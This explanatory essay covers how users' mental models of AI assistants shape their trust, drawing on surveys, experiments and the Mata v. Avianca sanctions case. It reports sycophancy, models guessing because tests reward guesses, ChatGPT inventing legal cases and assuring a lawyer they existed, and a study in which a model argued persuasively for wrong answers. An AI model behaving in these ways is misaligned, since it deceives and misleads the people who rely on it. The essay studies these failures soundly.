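# How users' mental models of an AI assistant change which behaviours are safe

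## Why the same answer can be safe for one user and unsafe for another

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that answer people in conversation using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. Many can also search the web or run code. Some users treat an assistant as a calculator that returns the right result if they put the question properly, others as a search engine, and others as a confidant they turn to for personal advice. These views affect whether users check the assistant's answers, what they tell it and how far they let it decide for them.

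Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give to end her lease. It answers "one month", but her lease says two. If she thinks of the assistant as a calculator, she sends the letter that evening and owes an extra month's rent. If she thinks of it as a search engine, she may look for the page the answer came from and notice that it concerns a different kind of tenancy. If she distrusts the assistant, she checks the lease and loses nothing. The answer is identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from its wording alone how dangerous it was. On other days, though, her distrust leads her to reject correct answers.

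### Mental models and folk theories

A user's mental model of an assistant is their beliefs about what it is, how it works and what it is good for. *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, distinguishes the user's model from the design model and the system image. The design model is the designer's own conception of the product, and the system image is what the product shows of itself through its controls, displays, error messages and manual. Users form their model by interpreting the system image because they have no access to the designer's conception. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman later included advertisements, press articles and experience with similar products in the system image.

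Don Norman's usual example is a refrigerator he once owned. It had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, but only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Each control was labelled for one compartment, though, so owners would naturally assume that it set the temperature of that compartment alone. Owners who acted sensibly on this false model could not get the temperatures right, and because each adjustment took 24 hours to settle, they learned little from experience.

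An assistant's system image consists mostly of its answers, which are fluent, often in the first person, and written in much the same tone whether the user asks about a sum or a bereavement. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces this "assistant voice" to developers' choices of instructions and settings, and notes that none of it is intrinsic to the underlying model. Feedback is also poor, since the tenant learns of her mistake weeks later and may never connect it with the conversation.

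Norman thought that conveying a consistent model was fairly easy for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet, but "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with an almost unlimited set of users. An AI assistant is about as general-purpose as software gets. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman also concluded, from watching people use calculators, text editors and other devices, that people's own mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people mix up devices that resemble each other. They may confuse an assistant with a search engine because it takes questions in a text box, or with a person because it replies "I understand". One user can also hold several, even conflicting, models of the same product. "Calculator believer" is therefore best read as a label for the belief at work when someone reads a particular answer, since the same person may be confiding in the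 assistant an hour later.

A folk theory is looser than a mental model. It is an informal explanation of how a system works that circulates among non-specialists. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, distinguish the two by purpose. People use a mental model for a task, and it has to let them work out what the system would do if they changed the input. A folk theory can be less complete and broader, including the motives of the company behind the product. For example, "It gets dates wrong for obscure people" belongs to a mental model, while "They make it flatter me so that I keep paying" is a folk theory, which may be useful even if it predicts no particular answer. Experts have folk theories too, since Lin uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, whoever gives it.

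Folk theories matter for safety because they determine how people interpret odd behaviour. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in language models, reports that some participants in its interviews and surveys took flattering or authoritative replies as deliberate attempts to persuade them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that users with a computing background, or long experience of language models, treated nonsensical replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced such replies of its own accord, and this frightened them. They were anthropomorphising the model, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to it.

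Even a complicated system can be predictable to its users. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms and asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well, even when a language model did the ranking, as long as the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it roughly as they would. When any of those conditions failed, they did little better than chance. An assistant that answers questions about leases, arithmetic and marriage follows no single concept, so there is some reason to expect its users to predict it badly.

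### Trust and reliance

The usual terms for how people act on their beliefs, trust and reliance, come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on automated machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with an assistant means whether the user accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect it. For example, a tired user may accept an answer that she half doubts.

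Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Experimenters measure over-reliance as the share of wrong answers that a person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of right answers that a person does not switch to. Lee and See call these failures "misuse" and "disuse", and their examples long predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours as the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

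Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. It does not require general wariness. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people with a weak one caught 18.7%. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, so that large differences in reliability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments instead of the whole product. Someone who trusts an assistant at 80% for everything may match its average reliability but misjudge its reliability on nearly every task.

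Some users adjust their trust to the situation. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and about a tenth described doing this. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". This respondent is adjusting how much doubt to act on, which is sensible but strictly a separate skill from calibration in Lee and See's sense, because the assistant is no more accurate when the stakes are low.

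Users who understand an AI system better do not always catch more of its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant, after planting spelling and grammar mistakes in its suggestions. Half watched a video on how to use the tool; the other half also learned how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people overconfident. The experiment was small, and a pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, so it would be rash to conclude that explaining how a system works does harm.

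### How an assistant's errors differ

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text, then train it further on example answers and human preferences. Its internal values then stay fixed during ordinary use. The product around the model determines what else goes into the text, such as the conversation so far, stored notes about the user, web pages or the output of a calculation. Lin stresses how much this surrounding software matters. In one example, a model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An answer may therefore rest on patterns learned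 in training, a web page just fetched or code that was actually run, and it can look the same in each case.

A model can produce a plausible answer even when it has no sound basis for one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model of the time for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain that some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model that has only been through the first stage of training should get at least as large a share of these facts wrong as the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers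 who optimise for those tests reward guesses. The argument also applies to models that search the web.

Missing facts explain only some of a model's errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models without web search often got a question wrong even though they answered correctly when asked separately for each fact it depended on. A user who tests an assistant on basic facts and gets correct answers can therefore overestimate how reliably it will answer questions that depend on those facts.

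A calculator has no comparable failure, because a wrong result means the user keyed in the sum incorrectly. The people Norman watched did have doubts about their calculators, and pressed the CLEAR button over and over, but they were unsure about what the button cleared. A search engine does lead people to falsehoods, but the user can open the page, which has an address and usually an author, and judge it. An assistant's false sentence may have no source page. Even when the sentence comes with a link, the model composed it, and the page may not support it.

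### Three beliefs

A user who thinks of the assistant as a calculator is right when it hands a sum to a program and reports the result. The belief fails when the user trusts an answer about a tenancy rule or a birthday just as much, and typically nobody checks it. A user who thinks of the assistant as a search engine is right when it has just fetched a page and links to it. This user expects some errors in the sources, but may treat an answer composed from memory as though someone had published it. Lin lists this confusion of generation with search among the distortions that user studies have documented.

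Lee and See divide the grounds of trust into performance (what a system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it), and they liken trust in purpose to faith in another person's goodwill. A user who sees an assistant as a calculator trusts its process, while one who sees it as a confidant trusts that it is on their side. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* says that people who overestimate how well a chatbot understands them may rely on it too heavily for help with their mental health or a legal problem. It also describes the sceptic, who makes the opposite mistake and ignores good help.

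### The expected cost of an answer

A simple formula puts these differences on one scale. The expected cost to a user of receiving an answer is

**e × u × L + (1 − e) × r × B + V**

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, u the chance that the user acts on a wrong answer unchecked, and L the loss if so. The second term covers right answers: r is the chance that the user rejects one, and B the benefit then lost. V is any harm that the answer does even when it is correct. Over-reliance enters through u and under-reliance through r. Both depend on the user's mental model, while e depends mostly on the assistant and the question.

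Suppose, using invented figures, that the tenant's question has e = 0.05, L = 2,000 (a month's rent), B = 100 (the price of asking an adviser instead) and V = 0. Each user then loses 100 × u from errors and 95 × r from rejecting right answers.

| User | u | r | Cost of errors | Cost of rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator believer | 0.95 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Search-engine believer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 9.5 | 69.5 |
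| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Calculator believer, after a warning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 9.5 | 69.5 |
| Sceptic, after a warning | 0.02 | 0.7 | 2 | 66.5 | 68.5 |

The same answer causes the calculator believer nearly twice the loss it causes the sceptic. If the developer adds a line telling users to check the answer, the calculator believer starts to behave like a search-engine believer, and her loss falls by 25.5. The sceptic had almost no over-reliance to remove, so the warning mainly leads him to discard more right answers, and his loss rises by 16.

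Lower stakes can reverse the result. If a mistake causes a loss of 200 instead of 2,000, the warning harms the calculator believer too, raising her expected loss from 9.5 to 15.5. Greater accuracy has a similar effect. With L back at 2,000 and e reduced to 0.01, the calculator believer's expected loss is 19 and the sceptic's is 50.5, so distrust is now the more harmful belief. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of checking, because they assume that a check takes no time and always catches the error.

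The warning does damage in the sceptic's case because it is the same for every answer, so it lacks specificity in Lee and See's sense. A warning attached only to the doubtful answers could lower u and leave r nearly unchanged, but the developer would need to know which answers those are, and Kalai and colleagues give reasons why models tend to guess instead of signalling doubt. The developer could also vary the warning by user. Warning everyone is a default, the behaviour an assistant shows when it knows nothing particular about the person. Warning only the calculator believers would be compensating, which means offsetting the errors that a user's mental model causes. The other way to adapt is matching, which means behaving as the user's mental model leads them to expect.

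V is the term that matters most for the confidant. Suppose the tenant is ending her lease because she is thinking of leaving the partner she lives with, and she asks the assistant whether she should go. She has no document to check the reply against, and even a reasonable reply can harm her. Her question is an example of oracle use, which means asking an assistant to supply a personal judgment, decision or message instead of help in reaching one's own. A sound verdict obtained that way may leave her with a choice she does not feel is hers. She may also put off talking to a friend. She has told a company things she would not have typed into a calculator, and Lin locates many of the privacy risks in the logs and profiles that products keep outside the model. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, also increases the first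 term of the formula, because it makes bad advice more likely and more welcome.

A notice to check the answer has little effect on V because it acts on u and r. A few bad answers may not weaken the confidant's trust either. Lee and See report, from research on close relationships, that trust based on another's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. Using invented figures again, suppose the confidant has u = 0.9, r = 0.05 and V = 50, and the other values are the same as in the first example. Her expected cost is 144.75. If the developer eliminated errors, the calculator believer's cost would fall to zero, but the confidant's would fall only to 55, of which 50 is V.

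## Finding out what users take an assistant to be

The lease example used invented values of u and r. A developer who wanted real ones would first have to find out what people believe about the assistant. Researchers have mostly done this in four ways: offering people a list of descriptions to choose from, holding group discussions or interviews, asking for a metaphor, or testing whether people can predict what a system will do. These methods measure different parts of a mental model, so a belief can look common under one and rare under another.

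### Surveys with fixed options

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Punya Mishra, 2026) analyses the results. Asked what an AI is doing when it answers a question, 45% of respondents chose looking up the exact answer in a database, and 28% chose guessing the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human wrote each answer. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing word-guessing and 44% the database. People apparently learn little about how a chatbot works from using it, just as the owners of Norman's refrigerator learned little about its thermostat.

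Respondents also struggled with the word "hallucination". About half (51%) knew that it refers to an AI making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. People who had never used a chatbot did slightly better than people who had.

The database figure needs some care because the four shares add up to 100%, so everyone counts as believing something, including people who had never thought about the matter. In the sample, 42% had never used a chatbot. Blind guessing among four options would give 25% correct answers, close to the 28% observed, but it would not give 45% for the database. The survey also treated only one option as correct. An assistant that searches the web before replying does look things up, so someone who chose the database was partly right about that kind of product.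 Someone who chose word-guessing may wrongly suppose that an assistant can do nothing else. Mishra argues that people who think an assistant uses a database are likely to trust its answers too much. That is plausible, but asking people how an assistant works cannot show whether they open the page behind an answer.

Other surveys cover use and trust rather than how people think chatbots work. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 45% said the interaction felt slightly human-like, 36% moderately, 5% completely and 12% not at all. Three-quarters of these regular users never changed the chatbot's tone settings, so most of them were describing the developers' default voice. Nearly a third (31%) used chatbots at least occasionally for personal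 and emotional support, such as talking through a relationship problem or an important decision.

Across the whole sample, 69% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on legal matters and 67% on health, but only 38% on personal relationships. People evidently vary their trust by topic, as Lee and See recommend. However, the survey did not measure how accurate chatbots are on each topic, so it cannot show whether people's trust varies with accuracy.

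The sample probably makes the British public look more trusting of chatbots than it is. Enock and Margetts matched it to the population by age, gender and region, but recruited everyone through Prolific, an online panel. In the sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Regular users' odds of trusting a chatbot's information were between 3 and 4.5 times those of other people, so a sample with too many regular users will overstate trust.

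### Focus groups and interviews

People choosing from a list of options can only report beliefs that the list's writer thought of. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, instead analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. Their folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it operates, what the chatbot is like, and what to expect of it. People formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from trying the chatbot, and by comparing it with familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used it.

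Knowing where a user's belief came from helps a developer decide what to change. Someone who hears "machine learning" might reasonably conclude that the machine is learning from her as she types. Clearer wording could correct that belief, but it probably wouldn't correct one she formed from the assistant's own replies.

Small interview studies and focus groups cannot show how common a belief is. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) found four different models of how products such as Gemini and ChatGPT work, but it was based on only 21 interviews. Members of a focus group also hear each other, so a theory that several of them voice may have come from one confident speaker.

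People's explanations can also misrepresent what they believe about an assistant. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people lack a clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and fall back on human verbs such as "thinking" and "reading". An interviewee who says that the assistant "read" her lease may have no odd beliefs about it. Interviews can also miss beliefs that people don't know they hold, since earlier research found people who treated computers as social partners without realising that they saw them as human-like.

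### Metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tried to get around this by asking each participant to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with some months missing. They told participants that they were interested in how people think, and that accuracy did not matter. After discarding answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, they had nearly 11,800 metaphors. Software sorted most of these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20.

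The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Only 2% compared AI to a friend. Another 5% named a library or an encyclopedia, so roughly one person in seven volunteered a comparison with something used to look things up, while 45% picked the database from Searchlight's list. The two studies asked different questions at different times, but a gap that large suggests that many people hold the database belief loosely and would choose it from a list but not think of it themselves.

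The labels are also weak evidence of how people behave. The "tool" group contains hammers, engines and Swiss Army knives as well as calculators, and one participant who chose a calculator added that its output may need adjusting. In the search-engine group, one person wrote that it was as if Google "just spit back the top answers instead of linking you to top pages", which fairly describes what a user loses by treating an assistant as a search engine. Another described a "genius friend" with little emotional capacity, who sounds like a poor person to confide in. A developer could not tell from any of these labels how often the person checks an answer.

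Metaphors are better at showing change. To score each metaphor for anthropomorphism, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For warmth and competence, they used software to measure whether the wording was closer in meaning to a list of warm or competent words than to a list of their opposites. Over the period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors of friends, teachers and assistants became more common, and those of computers and search engines less common. Individual scores can be very poor. For example, "shoddy thief" scored as warm, and a "forever friend" who cannot get up and leave scored as cold. The trend in monthly averages, each over a thousand people, can still be right if these errors stay the same from month to month, so it deserves more confidence than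 any one score. However, the data end in August 2024, and assistants have changed a great deal since.

The metaphors did help somewhat to predict trust. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in participants' trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised that to 21%.

### Prediction tasks

People can know what a system will do even if they describe it badly, and prediction tasks test that knowledge directly. In the social media experiment by Popowski and colleagues, participants practised with feedback, then made predictions without it and earned a bonus for accuracy. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all the researchers' conditions for being predictable and 54% of the time when it did not, compared with 50% by chance.

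Participants also wrote down how they thought the algorithm worked. Those who described it exactly right predicted 97.5% of the rankings, but 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a description that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One algorithm ranked posts purely by likes, but participants commonly thought retweets, replies or views counted too. Posts with many likes tend to have many of those as well, so the wrong theory still gave good predictions. It would fail for a post with many replies and few likes.

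People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can predict an assistant's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on a question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. On variations that reversed an assumption in the original question, their accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The sample is tiny, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is wide enough that a user saying "I understand it now" shouldn't count as a test result.

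Results also depend on what users' estimates are compared with. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had people write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and estimate how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits. But the researchers compared the estimates with measurements of activity inside a small language model after it had processed the instructions, rather than with ratings of the conversations that followed. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from how the traits were measured.

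For safety, users usually need to predict whether an answer will be right more than what it will be. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accordingly defines a mental model as a user's understanding of a system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. It describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted how accurately an AI would answer rounds of 12 trivia questions, and earned more the closer their predictions were. This tests whether people's trust matches the AI's accuracy on average. A participant could correctly predict that the AI would get nine of the 12 questions right without knowing which three it would get wrong, and would then lack what Lee and See call specificity.

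*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people see a model answer a few questions and infer where else it will succeed. The paper calls this the human generalization function, and shows that a model can be better on every question and still serve people worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A gets 70% of arithmetic questions and 20% of tenancy questions right, while model B gets 90% and 30%. A's arithmetic mistakes put its users off, so they take their tenancy questions to an adviser who is right 95% of the time. B's arithmetic impresses its users, so they ask it their tenancy questions too. With equal numbers of each kind of question, A's users get the right answer 82.5% of the time and B's users 60%.

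### Judging whether a belief is wrong

Once a developer has a list of beliefs, someone has to decide which of them are false and in what way. Mishra counts everyone who did not choose word-guessing, 72% of the sample, as wrong, which is too coarse for that. Lin proposes four distinctions for the purpose:

- how developers trained the model, as against what the finished product does;
- the whole range of answers a model could give, as against the one it happened to give;
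- the three places where information can sit, which are the model's internal values, the text it is currently working from, and storage outside it;
- being competent at a task, as against being an agent with beliefs and wishes.

Lin then sorts six common misconceptions by the distinction each one misses. All six start from something true.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it mixes up |
|---|---|---|
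| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train models to predict the next token | Training and finished product |
| It gives the average of the internet | Models learn from an enormous body of text | Range of answers and single answer |
| It copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Internal values and stored documents |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting leaves the model unchanged, but products may keep records | The three places for information |
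| Its safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Training and finished product |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

For both beliefs about memory, Lin asks where this particular product stores information and how it reuses it. Nothing the tenant types tonight changes the model's internal values, although the company may use its logs to train a later model. The model can use the conversation so far only while it fits within a length limit. Outside the model, the product may keep logs, a profile and notes, and feed some of them back into later conversations. "It remembers everything" may therefore be close to true if the product keeps detailed notes, and badly wrong if it keeps none. "It remembers nothing" is true of the model between conversations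 but false of any product that keeps logs.

The two errors lead to different harms. Suppose the tenant mentioned in spring that her partner's name is also on the lease. In autumn she asks in a new conversation how to give notice, assuming the assistant remembers this. If the product kept no note, the assistant answers as though she rented alone, and e is higher than she supposes. A user who thinks the assistant forgets everything may confide in it through an account he shares with his family, and the assistant may bring up what he said when his daughter asks for help with her homework. That harm belongs under V, because every answer he received may have been correct.

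Judging a user's belief means turning it into a prediction about a particular product, checking the prediction, and asking what the user would do wrong if it failed. Some false beliefs do no damage, as when a user thinks the assistant is a database but checks every answer that matters. The belief that "it only predicts the next word" is accurate about the model, yet it could do damage by leading a sceptic to reject a sum that the assistant worked out by running code.

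Lin drew the six misconceptions from scientific, public and institutional debate, so the taxonomy does not show how common each one is. The calculator belief is not on the list, but the second distinction covers it fairly well. Someone who asks once and takes the reply as the result assumes the model would give no other answer, yet Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays by asking three times. The last distinction is the most open to dispute, because it rests on Lin's view that current models lack human-like understanding. Developers mostly do not need to settle that question, since whether an assistant reliably gets notice periods right does not depend on it.

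### Several models, changing products and actual conduct

Even an accurate finding about a person's belief may not apply to their next conversation. In the Oxford survey, 91% of regular users turned to chatbots at least occasionally for practical tasks and 31% for personal support, so at least 22% must have done both. A study that collects one metaphor per person captures only one of the ways such a user may see a chatbot. Popowski and colleagues cite research in which people held conflicting theories of the same social media feed and kept using theories that the feed's behaviour contradicted. Researchers are likely to learn more by asking about a particular task ("when you ask it about your lease, where do you think the answer comes from?") than by asking about AI in general.

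Products change as well, sometimes faster than researchers publish. When an assistant gains web search, the belief that it works like a database becomes less false, and when it starts keeping notes, the belief that it remembers nothing becomes more dangerous, even though no user has changed their mind. The things users compare assistants to also change. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025, 65% said they at least sometimes saw AI summaries in their search results, and 13% were not sure how often they did. For these people, "it's like a search engine" may no longer mean a list of pages that other people wrote.

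Finally, what people say they believe about an assistant can differ from how they use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared an AI tool that made its errors on easier tasks with one that made them on harder tasks. This difference seems to have affected how well participants expected the tool to perform, but not, to a significant degree, how much they relied on it. People also misreport how often they ask an assistant to make a decision for them. A developer who wants to estimate u and r therefore has to ask users what they believe and also observe which answers they accept and reject when some of the answers are wrong.

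Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-report, and a product might also infer users' beliefs from what they say as they talk. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analysed 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, donated by 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, and few survey writers would have thought to ask about that. But such records don't show what users do outside the chat, such as whether a student checked an answer against her textbook.

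## When answers are treated as calculations or search results

A wrong answer usually does a user no harm until she acts on it. Before then, she may doubt it, look for a way to check it and interpret the result. A user who thinks of the assistant as a calculator has little reason to doubt its answers. If she thinks of it as a search engine, she may readily check them, but thinking of it that way can lead her to misread what she finds.

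### How an error gets past the user

A user who sees an assistant as a calculator will look for mistakes only in her own question, and if she finds none she will act on the answer. If she misses one, the assistant may miss it too and, unlike a calculator, give advice based on it. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, describes how the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT confidently advised on the larger sum, and following the advice might have broken tax rules.

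A user who doubts a calculator's result will enter the sum again. Repeating a question to an assistant sometimes exposes an error, as it did when Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a test by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which roughly half of the brands that AI models recommended changed when the researchers repeated a question. Other errors come back unchanged. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the startup Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, and 86% of the questions produced a repeatable conflict over facts. Product.ai sells a service that checks product claims, so it has an interest in such a result. But if each assistant tends to repeat its own figure, a shopper who asks the same one twice will usually get the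 same mistake.

Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, though that figure covers people with all kinds of beliefs about AI.

A user who thinks of the assistant as a search engine assumes that its answer came from an existing source. She knows that the source may be mistaken, out of date or behind a paywall, but it does not occur to her that there may be no source. If the assistant names a document and she cannot find it, she can still believe that it exists, because real documents are often hard to find.

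### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts what Schwartz did next.

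His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue his point, and it did so without citing any cases. Then he typed requests such as "show me more cases", and it made some up. Unlike a search engine, a language model can invent a case when asked for one.

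A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read none of the cases in it. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. Schwartz had already failed to find the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He testified that he had thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that the case might be unpublished or hard to obtain. Someone who reasons this way could even credit ChatGPT with finding cases that other databases lacked.

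In April the court ordered the lawyers to produce the cases, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with the *Varghese* excerpt. It starts with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then describes an Anish Varghese who could not board an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number belongs to a different case.

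Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He first gave the court the impression that these assurances had misled him before he filed. He later said that he had asked only in May, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and that the reply confirmed his suspicions. If so, the assurances played no part in either filing. Either way, they could not verify the case, because they came from the same process that had invented it. Even in May, Schwartz said, he concluded that there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects" of ChatGPT, so he had not quite given up his belief that it searched for cases.

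Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith because Schwartz knew of facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist, "consciously avoided confirming that fact", and made misleading statements to the court. The finding did not rest on Schwartz's ignorance of how ChatGPT worked, and Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine therefore explains the first filing much better than the second, which came after both the airline and the court had failed to find the cases. His testimony about that belief also deserves some caution, because he gave it while facing sanctions and Castel called part of it "highly dubious".

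The damage also reached LoDuca and Mata, whose own views of ChatGPT hardly mattered because LoDuca relied on a colleague of more than 25 years and Mata relied on his lawyers. A developer who considers only the person in the chat when estimating the loss from a wrong answer will leave out people like them.

### Why experience does not correct trust

Schwartz's mistake came to light because an opponent and a judge looked for the cases. Few users have anyone to check answers for them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares people's reliance on an adviser with and without such correction.

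In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Its record over the first four conversations was helpful (always right), mixed (right half the time) or unhelpful (always wrong). On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

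Participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and those in the second did not. The third randomly assigned people to get this feedback or not. The fourth gave everyone feedback and compared a language model with human advisers. In the third experiment, the last question was one that participants had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. In the other experiments, the adviser's last answer was right about half the time. The table gives the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

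| Experiment | Feedback | Participants' confidence | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | High | 51% | 45% | – |

People who got feedback on a language model's answers learned from its record. In the third experiment, 67% gave up a correct answer for a wrong one if the model had been right four times, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. A good record therefore made people easier to mislead when the model was then wrong. Without feedback, the model that had been wrong four times persuaded 48% and the one that had been right four times persuaded 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Feedback also helped less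 when people were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, 61% followed a model they had just seen get four questions wrong.

Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, who argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned them and often knew little about the subject, so the result does not show that people would trust a language model over a solicitor.

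Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an assistant mostly started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected people to start out cautious and gain trust as the assistant proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record. In the second, where nobody got feedback, its success at persuading people did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

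Participants noticed some of the falsehoods. When they disagreed with the adviser in the early conversations of the second experiment, they adopted the unhelpful model's answer 53% of the time and the helpful model's 83% of the time. Afterwards they also rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often. Yet on the last question they followed it just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but those inclined to think deeply about problems were somewhat harder.

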